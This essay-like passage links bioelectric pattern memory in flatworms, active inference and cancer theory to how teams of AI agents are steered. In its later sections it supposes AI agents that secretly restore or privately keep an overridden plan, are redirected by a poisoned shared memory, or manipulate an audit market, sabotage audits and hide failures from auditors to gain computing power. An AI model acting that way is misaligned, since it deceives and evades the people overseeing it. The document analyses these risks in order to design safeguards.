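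The table is a stored target, because the researchers could replace it with another creature's table and leave the rest of the program unchanged. In the stress-sharing simulation, the program compared each square with the finished picture, whereas here each cell makes the comparison itself. The simulation shows that a shared model is sufficient for self-assembly, which is all that Friston and colleagues claim when they call it a proof of principle. It does not show whether living cells contain anything like the table. The simulated cells also had help from the outside gradients, which fixed the creature's orientation and made groups of more than four cells more reliable.

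### A gradient and two thresholds

An older explanation, positional information, also relies on gradients. The biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed it in 1969. A source at one end of a tissue releases a substance that thins out with distance, and each cell switches genes on or off according to the local concentration. In the fruit fly embryo, a protein called Bicoid forms such a gradient from the head end. When mothers carry extra copies of its gene, the head region of their embryos extends further back.

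Let the concentration at a distance of x micrometres be

C(x) = exp(−x/100).

Cells turn blue above a concentration of 0.5, white between 0.5 and 0.2, and red below 0.2. C(x) equals these thresholds at 100 ln 2 ≈ 69 and 100 ln 5 ≈ 161 micrometres, which are the boundaries between colours. The tissue forms three stripes, though no cell has any information about stripes.

The same cell can also be described as inferring its position. In this description, it has a model of the gradient, calculates x = −100 ln C from the concentration it senses, and turns blue if x is below 69, white if x is between 69 and 161, and red otherwise. It changes colour at the same concentrations as before, so we can't tell from the pattern which description is right.

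Doubling the source's output doesn't help either. It moves the threshold cells' boundaries to about 139 and 230 micrometres. The inferring cells make the same mistake, because their model is still based on the source's old output.

A better experiment would change how reliable a signal is without changing its average. Suppose a cell has two cues to its position, one indicating 60 micrometres and the other 80. If both are equally noisy, the best estimate is 70, and the cell turns white. If the second cue then fluctuates twice as widely around the same average, Bayes' rule gives the first cue four times the weight of the second, the estimate drops to 64, and the cell turns blue. If cells always weighted the two cues equally, the estimate would stay at 70 on average, so the boundary between blue and white would blur but not shift. A shift would be evidence that cells take reliability into account,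 though a chemical circuit that damps fluctuating inputs could produce it too, in which case "inference" would be a description of what the circuit does.

A cell can estimate its own position without any record of what belongs elsewhere, so evidence that it does so wouldn't show that it has a model of the whole body. Experimenters could test for such a record by keeping a cell's own positional cues constant and changing the cells around it. The simplest kind of cell, which responds only when its own cues cross a threshold, wouldn't react, while a cell with a record of the whole body would detect that its neighbours were out of place. Axolotl cells do respond to neighbours with different positional memories, which counts against the simplest threshold account, but a local rule about which neighbours belong together would also explain this. The strongest evidence for a shared model would be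 that changing one record made many cells build a different, coherent form.

### The objection that cells only behave as if they infer

Some active inference researchers would say that requiring such a record is too strict. Under the free energy principle, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as inferring what lies outside. Its boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates inside from outside in the statistical sense that an observer who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the outside by also observing the inside. For a cell, the blanket might be the state of its surface.

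Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found counterexamples to the result behind an early version of the principle, which Friston published in 2013. *Knowing one's place* relies on the same 2013 paper for its proof. The argument was that D, the gap between the system's supposed belief and the one Bayes' rule would give, must be zero because it doesn't change as the inside of the system changes. But a constant gap need not be zero, and Biehl and colleagues constructed a case that meets the principle's conditions and in which D can be as large as one likes. They note that their criticism doesn't affect work that assumes a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. The eight simulated cells therefore still build their creature, since the researchers programmed them to minimise free energy, but the proof gives no reason to think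 that real cells minimise it.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, accept some of these points but deny that any refutes the principle. They say that early versions omitted a condition on how the inside and outside may influence each other, and that the counterexamples violate that condition. They also point out that approximate inference allows D to be large. In their version, the belief is encoded by the average internal state for a given blanket state, rather than by the internal state at a given moment.

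Biehl and colleagues had already raised a problem for versions of this kind. If the state of the blanket determines the belief, it is unclear why the inside of the cell, rather than its surface, encodes that belief. The reply may rescue the mathematics, but it makes the principle weaker evidence that the cell stores a model.

The philosophical objection would remain even if the mathematics were flawless. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) distinguish inference with a model, in which scientists use a model to describe a system, from inference within a model, in which the system itself does the inferring. They argue that the success of the mathematics alone can't justify moving from the first to the second. For example, forecasters can model a storm successfully without the storm itself inferring anything.

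Proponents of active inference apply its language very widely. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) write that the interior of a rock "knows" that its surroundings are well below the rock's melting point, although they don't count rocks as agents. A description that fits both rocks and embryos can't show that an embryo's cells share a model of the body.

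*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that these interpretations lie on a continuum from useful description to literal claim. Pezzulo and Levin likewise allow for a range, from full internal models to models that are only implicit in how an organism behaves. They add that any claim about an organism's actual organisation needs empirical testing.

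A school of fish can follow a gradient of light although each fish senses only the brightness where it is. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) starts from the school's movements and constructs a generative model that would account for them, including a belief about which way it gets darker. That belief belongs to a model of the school as a whole, and no fish needs a copy of it.

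### Giving AI agents a common model

Engineers don't have to settle this dispute, because they can give AI agents a common model and inspect it. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence*, a paper mainly from the company VERSES that first appeared in 2022, proposes networks of people and machines that share a model in this way. In its example, six friends in a dark room each touch a different part of an elephant. They quickly agree on what it is because they share the concepts of a trunk, a leg and a tail, and words for them. Similarly, AI agents that share parts of a model could exchange probabilities and use one another's observations.

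Friston and colleagues set out stages of development that end in "shared intelligence", a collective of people and machines that can take one another's perspective. They call the practical demonstration of this stage aspirational but its theory established, citing four works that include the eight-cell simulation. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) covers part of the engineering. It describes agents whose components all perform the same free-energy calculation, so that designers can connect agents in the same way as they connect the components within each agent.

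Agents that share beliefs can mislead each other even when they all have the same model. Suppose an agent sees evidence that favours a hypothesis by three to one and tells a second agent, which adopts the same odds and reports them back. If the first agent treats the report as new evidence, its odds rise to nine to one, although neither agent has observed anything new. *Belief sharing* (2024) found echo chambers of this kind in simulations, and also agents that came to doubt their own correct observations. Both problems shrank when agents passed on what their observations implied instead of their overall conclusions.

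A shared model can also make agents obstruct each other. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) placed two agents on a three-by-three grid, where both knew of the same apple. Without a model of each other, both went for it, and only one got it. When one agent also modelled the other's beliefs and probable actions, it searched elsewhere and found a second apple. In another task, two agents had to swap corners. Without a model of each other, they collided in the middle and got permanently stuck, but an agent that anticipated the other's route went around.

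Pitliya and colleagues present this as an advance on earlier active inference work, which mostly assumed that all agents had identical models. Their agent keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to the other agent, which may have different knowledge and goals. That departs from the lesson drawn from cells, but it seems the better design for AI agents that serve different people. However, the grid was tiny, and the agents could see each other's positions perfectly.

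*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) builds on the same separation and makes each agent give weight to the other's welfare. It also discusses how much of the resulting cooperation depends on active inference, since any agent that used Bayes' rule and modelled itself and others might do as well.

Agents can also develop shared models without an engineer supplying them. In the simulations of *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026), agents that communicated with their neighbours formed cohesive groups that matched the clusters in their network. An engineer who relied on this process could end up with several groups that agree internally but disagree with one another.

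Copies of a language model literally share a generative model, because they use the same parameters to predict text. They still crowded onto the same server in the experiments on shared resources. The eight cells avoided crowding because their model listed eight different places and their random leanings helped them choose different ones. AI agents therefore need their common model to provide a division of roles and some way to settle who takes which.

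The cells also had an advantage that AI agents often lack, because their model could not be wrong about a creature that did not exist until they built it. Warehouse robots need a model of what they should achieve, but they also need a map of where the shelves are, and that map can be wrong. If all the robots use the same faulty map, they will make the same mistake, and none will have a different map that could expose it. Friston and colleagues warn against losing a healthy diversity of perspectives, and reject collectives of replaceable copies as a pattern for complex agents.

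A fair test would compare a team that has an explicit common model with a team that receives the same information as ordinary instructions. The experimenters could then put an error into the model, or distort the messages as in the cell simulation, and see which team notices the problem and recovers. They would also have to check the outcome against what people wanted, since agents that share a bad target will still agree. An explicit model makes that check easier, because people can read the target before the agents start work.

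## Two-headed flatworms and changing what a collective builds

Planarians are freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. In one species, a few days in a drug can make a piece grow a head at each end. Its descendants keep growing two heads, although nobody has edited their genes. Levin and his co-authors conclude that the tissue stores a record of what to build and that experimenters can rewrite it. The lesson for AI is that people who want to redirect a collective should change the shared state that holds its target, not its parts. For a team of AI agents, that might mean editing a common plan instead of retraining every agent.

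How broadly the lesson applies depends on how much information the worm's tissue stores. If the tissue stores a record of the whole body, experimenters should be able to change that record to make the worm grow many different bodies, but with only a switch they can choose among the few outcomes the tissue can already produce.

### Two heads from a few days in octanol

Biologists have cut planarians in almost every conceivable way, and according to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* most of the cuts produce a complete worm. A piece from the middle of the body grows a head at its front wound and a tail at its rear wound, so something must determine which of the two the cells build at each wound.

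Nogi and Levin reported in 2005 that blocking gap junctions often disrupts this decision and produces two-headed worms, and Oviedo, Levin and colleagues showed in 2010 that the change persists through later cuts. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues followed the effect over many rounds of regrowth in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017). They cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica* worms from one clone. Within half an hour they put the middle pieces into water containing octanol, which blocks gap junctions. They kept the pieces there for three days, renewing the solution daily, and then moved them to spring water. After three weeks, 25% of the 593 pieces had become two-headed worms and 72% looked normal. The remaining 3% or so had no eyes and no recognisable body plan.

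Octanol leaves the tissue within a day, but the change lasted. When the researchers cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms and let the middles regrow in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. The same happened after every later cut, over months, until the worms were too small to cut. It also happened when worms split in two by themselves, which is how they usually reproduce.

A mutation is an unlikely explanation, because a second drug could undo the change. The drug, SCH-28080, blocks an ion pump, which makes the inside of the cells more negative. Durant and colleagues cut 102 two-headed worms and gave them the drug, and 34% grew back with one head. These worms still had one head after at least four more rounds of cutting. Every worm in an equally large control group without the drug grew two heads.

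The choice of drug followed from earlier work on voltage. *A chemical genetics approach reveals H,K-ATPase-mediated membrane voltage is required* (2011) found that cells at a wound must depolarise, or become less negative inside, before they switch on front-end genes and form a brain. In *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals* (2019), Durant, Bischof and colleagues depolarised the injured tissue for only the first three hours after the cut. Gene activity had changed by the sixth hour, and two-headed worms developed over the following days even though the drug had washed out.

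### Worms that only look normal

For over a decade, the laboratory assumed that the one-headed worms in these experiments had escaped the drug's effect. In the 2017 study, Durant and colleagues cut 155 of them again in plain water, and 23% grew two heads. The rest looked normal, but when the researchers cut them again, about the same proportion grew two heads. Durant and colleagues call these normal-looking worms cryptic. A second dose of octanol did not change the odds, as 24.5% of 439 cryptic worms grew two heads.

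Pezzulo, LaPalme and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bistability of Somatic Pattern Memories* that the outcome is a separate "coin flip" for each piece. Two pieces of the same worm can turn out differently, but all the cells within a piece have the same outcome, and no worm ends up as a patchwork of head and tail cells.

They compare the cryptic worms to a brain whose memories become stronger and more elaborate with each recall, because some of the worms become permanently two-headed at each cut. A constant rate of switching would explain this equally well, without anything inside a worm becoming stronger. If a quarter of the one-headed worms switch at every cut and no two-headed worm switches back, 0.75⁵, or about 24%, still have one head after five cuts.

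Durant and colleagues found no difference between cryptic and ordinary worms in where stem cells were dividing or in the several head and tail genes they examined. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that cryptic worms had a second depolarised region near the tail, whereas ordinary worms are depolarised mainly at the head.

The dye shows only the outermost 50 micrometres or so of tissue, and the comparison concentrated on cryptic worms that later grew two heads, so it doesn't establish that someone could use the dye to pick those worms out beforehand. Changing the voltage gives better evidence. When the researchers cut 100 cryptic worms and then treated them with SCH-28080, only 1% grew two heads.

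A change in voltage pattern can also outlast the treatment that caused it. Pezzulo and colleagues soaked uncut worms for three days in nigericin, a drug that carries potassium across cell membranes, and found the tissue still depolarised three weeks after removing it. They write that the change became stronger between the first week and the third, but they also report no significant difference between the two. The experiment did not test what those worms would regrow after being cut.

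### A switch that stays where it is pushed

Most of these results fit a system with two attractors. Let x describe the tissue at the rear wound, with −1 for a tail and +1 for a head, and let I be a push from outside, such as a drug:

dx/dt = x − x³ + I.

Without a push, x has three resting points: −1, 0 and +1. The one at 0 is unstable, so x ends up at −1 if it starts below 0 and at +1 if it starts above.

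To move x from tail to head, the push must overcome the pull back towards −1. That pull is strongest at x = −1/√3, where x − x³ is −2/(3√3), or about −0.385. A push of 0.3 is therefore too weak. x stops at about −0.79 and returns to −1 when the push ends. A push of 0.5 is strong enough, but it needs about 5 units of time to bring x up to 0. If it ends after 4 units, x has only reached about −0.3 and falls back. If it lasts for 6, x has passed 0 and continues to +1 without the push. It then stays there until a strong and long enough push in the opposite direction moves it back.

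The worms behave this way, although nothing in the equation represents a worm. A brief treatment has a permanent effect, and an opposite treatment can reverse it. Durant and colleagues also describe signals for the two ends that suppress each other, which is suitable chemistry for a switch. Even a tail that has started to form can be lost. When the researchers applied octanol from the second to the fifth day, after a tail gene had become active at the rear wound, the gene's activity disappeared in three of ten worms and weakened in another three.

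Explaining cryptic worms requires an addition to the model, because they have ordinary tails but respond differently to the next cut. Suppose a cut resets x to a random value that decides the outcome. If these values follow a bell curve with an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 25% of them are above 0 and produce a head. Lowering the average to −0.7 reduces this to 1%. These figures only illustrate the idea, but they match the results for cryptic worms without and with SCH-28080.

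Whatever sets the average has to outlast the drug, so the tissue must hold some lasting state besides its visible anatomy. In Durant and colleagues' model, a signal from the head normally ensures that the rear wound grows a tail. The depolarised tail of a cryptic worm interrupts this signal, and the head and tail outcomes then compete at random. If this model is right, the worm keeps a record that affects only the odds of a second head.

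### Regrowing a worm without a picture of one

Chemical models can explain much of regeneration without a stored plan. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that two reacting substances can form a pattern in initially almost uniform tissue. In the best-known version, one substance promotes its own production and spreads slowly, while the other suppresses the first and spreads quickly. A small excess of the first grows into a peak and prevents other peaks from forming nearby. If a head develops wherever there is a peak, a cut piece of tissue can form a new peak and regrow a head there.

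Such patterns usually have a fixed spacing, so a short piece would not produce a small worm with the right proportions. Werner and colleagues, in *Scaling and regeneration of self-organized patterns* (2015), solved this in a model by adding a third substance whose level adjusts the spacing to the tissue's length. The model reproduces how flatworm fragments of different sizes restore a properly scaled body plan.

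Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a more detailed model of how planarian pieces establish front and back, which accounts for the effects of a wide range of drugs and genetic treatments. Their tests of its predictions pointed to the nervous system. According to Tufts University's *Scientists unlock new role for nervous system in regeneration* (2019), the direction of the nerve fibres determines how chemical signals are redistributed in a piece, and so which end grows the head. The fibres would then act as a record of direction. A bar magnet has a similar record, since cutting it in half produces two magnets, each with a north and a south pole, although the metal contains no plan of a magnet.

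This suggests a simple reason why two-headed worms stay two-headed. If their nerves run towards a head at each end, a piece from the middle may inherit that arrangement. But two-headed worms don't produce two-headed offspring in every species. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* followed the offspring of two-headed microscopic flatworms through dozens of divisions and found only one-headed animals. Nerve direction also doesn't easily explain the cryptic worms, whose nervous systems looked normal. They are better evidence for a hidden record than the two-headed worms, whose anatomy could itself be the record.

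The role of voltage is also unsettled. Biologists agree that a set of signals called the Wnt pathway establishes the head-to-tail axis. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* gives two possible triggers for this process, a difference in voltage and the transport of signalling molecules to the wound.

### What would show a stored target

A voltage pattern could guide growth as a map of the finished body, as a code that the cells translate, or as a trigger for something they can already do. In simulations, tissues can evolve to reach a target shape by any of these routes, so getting the right shape doesn't show which one a real tissue uses. It would be more telling if experimenters could produce many different outcomes, read the pattern before the tissue builds anything, and predict a new form from a change they made.

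Treatments that alter voltage or gap junctions can give planarians two heads or none, and suppressing certain genes can give them two tails. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* lists several different ways to produce two heads, including a gap junction blocker, a drug that opens chloride channels, and drugs that disturb signalling by serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine. When such different treatments produce the same form, the form probably depends more on the states available to the tissue than on any information in the treatment.

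*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that when researchers cut the heads off worms of another planarian species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, and treated them briefly with octanol, some grew heads resembling those of three other species. Their brains changed shape as well. So the tissue can reach more than two forms. But the researchers could not choose which head a worm would grow, and although the treatment may produce a different existing form, it doesn't let anyone design a new one. The researchers' simulation of cells and physical forces reproduced the changes.

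If there is a code, researchers can read only a little of it. They can say that a depolarised wound in a planarian tends to become a head. But McMillen and Levin concede that no existing model predicts what would grow if half of a worm's stem cells came from a species with a differently shaped head. The worm might grow either species' head, a hybrid, or a head that never stops changing shape.

In some animals voltage seems to work only as a trigger. Frogs don't normally regrow legs, but a suitable change in voltage can cause a young frog to regrow one with muscles, working nerves and toes. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* notes that the applied voltage contained no information about those structures.

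The best evidence for something richer is a report by Pezzulo and colleagues that models of bioelectric networks have become accurate enough to propose repairs for complex birth defects. But those repairs restore the normal form, so the tissue may already have had what it needed to build it. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers designed a voltage pattern for a body that no species has, imposed it briefly, and the tissue then built that body.

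The planarian experiments meet the minimal definition of a stored target, because a lasting physical state influences how many heads a worm grows, and drugs can change that state while the genes stay the same. The experiments don't show that the tissue contains a picture of the worm, and they give no reason to think the cells want one head or two.

### Artificial cells with a target people can change

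Neural cellular automata show that a collective can be steered even when its parts plainly have no goals of their own. They are grids of simulated cells that all run the same small neural network. The network updates each cell's state based only on the states of that cell and its immediate neighbours.

Mordvintsev, Randazzo, Niklasson and Levin (2020) introduced a well-known version in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*. Each cell held 16 numbers. Four set its colour and transparency, and the cells could use the rest to influence one another. The researchers trained the network until a single starting cell grew into a chosen picture, such as a lizard. When they included damage in the training, the cells also learned to repair it.

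After training, the cells had no copy of the picture to compare themselves with. The network's parameters, which were the same in every cell, determined what they would build. The lizard is therefore a bad example of the lesson, because the obvious way to get a different picture is to retrain the cells.

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), the same four researchers looked for other ways to change what the cells build. They left the original network unchanged and mixed in cells running a different one, trained to make the whole group produce a lizard without a tail or one with a red body. In a related system, where cells arranged in the shape of a handwritten digit had to settle on a single label for it, a minority of altered cells could make the others label it an eight. The researchers also changed the lizard by modifying its cells' internal states, which is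 closer to what a drug does to a worm's voltages.

Later systems were designed to be steered from the start. In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (2022), Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi gave the cells a code for the desired outcome at every step. Changing the code changed what the cells did without changing the network, and the method still worked when only some of the cells received the code. In some cases it also worked in situations absent from training.

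The code is a stored target in the full sense, and we can call it one without assuming that the cells want anything. But it works because training made the cells respond to such codes. The same code would have no effect on the original lizard cells. The advice to leave the parts alone therefore applies only after evolution or an engineer has made the parts responsive to a common target.

### Editing the plan of an AI team

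Stated without reference to goals, the lesson is that a temporary change to a shared state can move a collective from one self-sustaining pattern to another. The biology supports this version well, and it can apply to AI agents. Suppose a team of coding agents follows a shared style guide and also imitates the code already in the project. If someone changes the guide for a week and then changes it back, the project may contain so much code in the new style that the agents keep imitating it even after the old guide is restored.

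The stronger version, in which people can write any target they like, fits AI teams better than it fits worms. A written plan can describe an enormous number of outcomes, and people can read it, edit it, and predict what the team should do differently as a result. But the agents may not follow the plan. Some of the agents that Paliskara and colleagues studied had the information they needed and failed to act on it.

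Unlike a planarian cell, an AI agent may also be able to edit the plan itself. An agent that disagrees with a new plan could restore the old one, or keep working from a copy in its private notes. It is therefore safer to store the plan where agents can read it but not change it, and to check their notes as well.

Attackers could also exploit easy steering. One malicious message in a shared memory could change an AI team's behaviour much as a few days in octanol changed the worms' regeneration, and deleting the message might not undo the damage. The cryptic worms seemed normal until someone cut them, and an AI team might likewise work normally until a restart forces it to rebuild its plans from altered notes. To check for such damage, engineers could copy the team into a test environment, replace some agents, clear their conversations and see whether the group returns to its intended behaviour.

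### The alignment compiler

Lyons and colleagues want to specify outcomes rather than flip switches. They start from the anatomical compiler, a hypothetical technology that would translate a description of a body part into the signals that make cells build it. A doctor would specify a healthy hand, for example, and leave the molecular details to the cells. By analogy, they propose an alignment compiler that would use markets to steer people and AI systems towards outcomes people want.

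Their model is a proposal for central banks. Suppose a bank wants total spending in the economy to grow by 5% a year. It could create a futures contract whose price rises when traders expect growth above the target and falls when they expect growth below it. The bank would then adjust its policy until the price settled at the desired level. It could even automate this, tightening policy every time a trader bought a contract and loosening it every time a trader sold one short, which is a bet on a lower value.

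With an alignment compiler, Lyons and colleagues would instead use the market to ask AI systems what people would have to change before the systems acted in line with them. They argue that markets induce participants to reveal their real beliefs, because mistaken or dishonest bets lose money. People could then respond to the prices, possibly automatically, by making helpful changes to their own behaviour.

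Part of this proposal requires only a shared state that can be steered. The bank compares a price with a target and corrects its policy, much as a thermostat corrects a temperature. Anything that reliably tracked the outcome could replace the price, and the people or machines affected by the policy would only need to respond to the policy. Worms and cellular automata are relevant evidence for this part of the proposal.

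The claim that a market would produce honest answers assumes much more, namely that each trader has a belief about the future, cares about the payoff, and trades accordingly. No planarian cell has to forecast how many heads the worm will have, so we can't conclude from worms that a market would get the truth from an AI system. That claim rests on economics, and economists' usual argument for it assumes that traders care about the outcome only because of what their contracts pay.

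AI agents may care about the price for other reasons. Suppose a company sells contracts that pay $1 if its AI agents pass a safety audit, and gives the agents more computing power whenever the price falls because it thinks they need the extra power to behave well. The agents know they have an 80% chance of passing, and the price is 80 cents. One agent sells 1,000 contracts, which pushes the price steadily down to 60 cents. It receives an average of 70 cents for contracts worth 80, so it expects to lose $100. If the extra computing power is worth $500 to the agent, it still expects to gain $400 overall by misleading the market.

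Other traders can make this more expensive. Anyone who knows the true chance can buy at 60 cents, expect a profit of 20 cents per contract, and push the price back up. But this only works if some traders know the true chance and have a reason to act on it. If most of the traders are copies of the same model, they may all want more computing power and leave the price where it is. An automated system might also hand over the computing power before anyone corrects the price.

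Another problem is that the agents can decide the result. Hardly any trader can noticeably change a country's total spending, but an agent can sell contracts at 80 cents, fail the audit on purpose, and keep the whole 80 cents. The company could let its agents bet only on passing, but because the contract pays for a good audit, it would reward agents for hiding their failures from the auditors as much as for behaving well.

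The company could also bar agents from trading on their own conduct and leave the forecasts to outsiders. This would remove the temptation to sabotage the audit, but outsiders don't know what the agents intend, and the alignment compiler is supposed to draw out that private knowledge.

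## Cancer as cells cut off from the body's signals

According to Levin's theory of cancer, a cancer cell has lost contact with the signals that tied it to the body, and it may behave normally again if it regains that contact. Lyons and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. When a part does harm, they look for a broken connection to repair rather than bad values to correct. On this view, an AI agent that fails an audit on purpose may have lost such a connection, even if it seems to have turned against the people it works for.

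### Smaller selves

Prolonged stress or an oncogene (a gene that can cause cancer) can disconnect a cell from the bioelectric network around it. In Levin's account, the cell then loses access to the tissue's setpoint and goes back to mainly feeding, moving and dividing, as its single-celled ancestors did. It treats the rest of the body as surroundings to take resources from and dump waste into. Lyons and colleagues conclude that cancer cells are no more selfish than other cells and "just have smaller selves".

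In Levin's terms, a cancer cell's cognitive light cone has shrunk. Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, compare cancer to a dissociative identity disorder of the body. They add that today's robots and computers can't develop anything like it, because their parts are passive and have no significant agendas. That seems right for the chips in a laptop, but the members of an AI team pursue tasks, so the comparison could apply to them.

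The idea doesn't require cells to have selves, because when a cell's connections close, the pattern it helps to restore can shrink whatever the cell cares about. The account then makes two testable predictions: tumour cells should be disconnected from the tissue around them, and reconnecting them should make tumours rarer.

### Externalities and the limits of a light cone

Lyons and colleagues extend the account to economics, where an externality is an effect on other people that prices leave out. In their example, Alice's loud parties keep her neighbour Bob awake. If the parties are worth $10 to her and sleep is worth $20 to him, he can pay her $15 to stop, and both are $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 and his sleep $10, he will put up with the noise. A perfectly rational Bob has made a choice in both cases, so Lyons and colleagues argue that standard economics has no room for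 externalities. They count the trouble and expense of bargaining among the things Bob weighs.

Their solution defines an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone. For example, carbon monoxide is an externality for someone who can't notice it, and a detector brings it inside the cone. A storm stops being an externality for someone who buys insurance, although they still can't control the weather.

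This definition suggests a different remedy from the story about smaller selves. In that story, the cancer cell does harm because its cone is too small, but the carbon monoxide detector enlarges the potential victim's cone. Bob could likewise buy earplugs without Alice caring any more about his sleep. Lyons and colleagues expect shared signals to widen both cones at once, but either cone can widen without the other. A monitor that detects and blocks an AI agent's harmful actions protects people even if the agent remains indifferent to them.

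### Tumours in tadpoles

The main experiments behind the theory used embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Chernet and Levin (2013), in *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, gave the embryos one of four oncogenes, which made some of them grow tumour-like lumps. Cells were depolarised both in the lumps and at sites where lumps had yet to appear. The researchers then added ion channels that hyperpolarise cells, making their insides more negative. Medical Xpress' *Bioelectric signals can be used to detect early cancer* (2013) reports that both channels they tried, one for chloride and one for potassium, made tumours substantially less common.

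A later experiment used light to control the voltage. Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, injected one cell of each 16-cell embryo with instructions for making two proteins. One was a mutant form of KRAS, a protein involved in many human cancers, and the other hyperpolarised the cell in response to light. Starting four hours later, they exposed some of the embryos to flashes of light for a day.

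Compared with no light treatment, light reduced the share of embryos that developed tumours by 32% in those with a light-driven proton pump and by 31% in those with a light-gated channel. In a related study, the same oncogene produced tumours in about 35% of embryos, which a reduction of this size would lower to about 24%. Tumours that had already formed disappeared in 31% more of the treated embryos. Three cancer drugs had no such effect at the doses tested, though the researchers say other doses or timings might work.

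The pump and the channel work differently, so the voltage itself probably made the difference, which is good evidence that it helps cause these tumours rather than merely changing along with them. But the researchers call the growths "tumor-like structures", and they appeared within days of an injection, whereas most human cancers develop over years. Another limitation is that the light-gated channel hyperpolarised the cells only because tadpoles live in water with very little sodium. The fluid around human cells is high in sodium, so opening the same channel there would let sodium in and depolarise them.

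Human tumour cells are often depolarised too. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives a voltage of −13 millivolts for breast cancer cells taken from patients, compared with −60 for normal breast cells. That comparison can't show whether the depolarisation or the cancer came first. The review *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* describes abnormal voltage as a consequence of oncogenes, but one that can also drive malignant behaviour in certain contexts.

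A bigger problem for the lesson about reconnection is that these experiments changed the cells' voltage, not their connections. Chernet and Levin traced the effect to a transporter that carries butyrate, a small molecule that influences which genes are active. They later found signs that bacteria in the tadpoles produce the butyrate. A hyperpolarised cell may therefore stop forming a tumour because its butyrate supply has changed, without regaining any information about the shape of the body.

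### Tumours that stay connected

Levin's laboratory has also tested the connections directly, and the results don't fit the simple account. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, injected the KRAS oncogene along with two dyes, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one too large. In all five tadpoles they examined, the small dye had spread from the tumour cells into the rest of the body, so these tumours had formed without being cut off.

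The researchers then blocked gap junctions with an altered junction protein. This produced fewer tumours, whereas it should have produced more if disconnection causes cancer. The share of embryos with tumours fell from about 35% to about 28% when the block was on the same side of the body as the oncogene, and to about 19% when it was on the opposite side. Adding junctions on the opposite side, or throughout the body, increased the share by 6 to 11 percentage points.

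To explain this, Chernet and colleagues suggest that the left and right halves of the embryo restrain each other's growth, and that a half with blocked junctions sends out a stronger restraining signal. They chose several of the model's assumptions to fit the results, but they also confirmed a new prediction from the model, that the effect would be strongest when the block and the oncogene were on the left and right rather than on the back and belly.

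Research on mammals supports both sides. Chernet and colleagues cite mice that lack one gap junction protein and develop spontaneous liver tumours 25 times as often as usual. They also report that most clinically relevant tumour cells make less gap junction protein than normal cells. But breast cancer and melanoma cells can use gap junctions to spread. In *Neurons as stromal drivers of nervous system cancer formation and progression*, Anastasaki, Gao and Gutmann review how neurons help nervous system cancers start and progress, with a focus on coupling through gap junctions and synapses.

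Tumours also send signals. They release substances that attract new blood vessels, and Moreddu and Levin describe how tumours induce nearby healthy cells to secrete growth factors. Some tumours hide from the immune system by displaying fewer of the molecules it uses to recognise them. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that cancer cells communicate, cooperate and hide. Some cancers may start when cells lose contact with the body, but a growing tumour can depend on that contact. Faster-growing lineages within a tumour also displace slower ones, which lost contact doesn't explain.

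Signals from the body can also cause cancerous behaviour. *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (Chernet and Levin, 2014) describes earlier experiments in which depolarising one group of cells made pigment cells elsewhere in the tadpole multiply and invade blood vessels. The pigment cells had no DNA damage, and a signal involving serotonin had reached them as usual. In the 2014 study, hyperpolarising cells far from the oncogene reduced tumours by roughly 30% to 40%. So distant tissue can suppress or provoke cancerous behaviour, depending on its own state.

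### Coupling without goals

A single equation can express both possibilities. Let x be a cell's state, where 1 is the quiet state of healthy tissue and 0 is the state of a cell that keeps dividing. Then

dx/dt = a(p − x) + k(m − x).

Here p is the state the cell would have when alone, m is the state of the surrounding tissue, a is the strength of the cell's own pull and k is the strength of the coupling. The equation roughly describes how voltage behaves, since the current through a gap junction depends on the voltage difference between the two cells. It has the same form as the equation for the heated room, so the cell settles at

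x = (a·p + k·m)/(a + k).

With a = 1, p = 0, m = 1 and strong coupling (k = 9), the cell settles at 0.9 and does not divide. If the coupling fails (k = 0), the cell goes to 0 and divides. Reconnecting it restores it to 0.9. The cell had a tendency to divide all along, and the tissue was holding it in check. The model therefore reproduces the story of smaller selves without assuming that cells have selves.

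But other faults can produce the same symptom. If an oncogene raises the cell's own pull to a = 9, the cell settles at 0.5 even though its connections are intact. This would fit the tadpole tumours that still exchanged dye with the body. The light treatment probably worked by changing p. Once p is 1, a cell in healthy tissue stays at 1 with or without connections.

Coupling is harmful when the surrounding tissue is faulty. Suppose a healthy cell with p = 1 sits in tissue where m = 0. Alone, the cell would keep p = 1. With a = 1 and k = 9, the tissue lowers p to 0.1, much as the depolarised cells changed the distant pigment cells.

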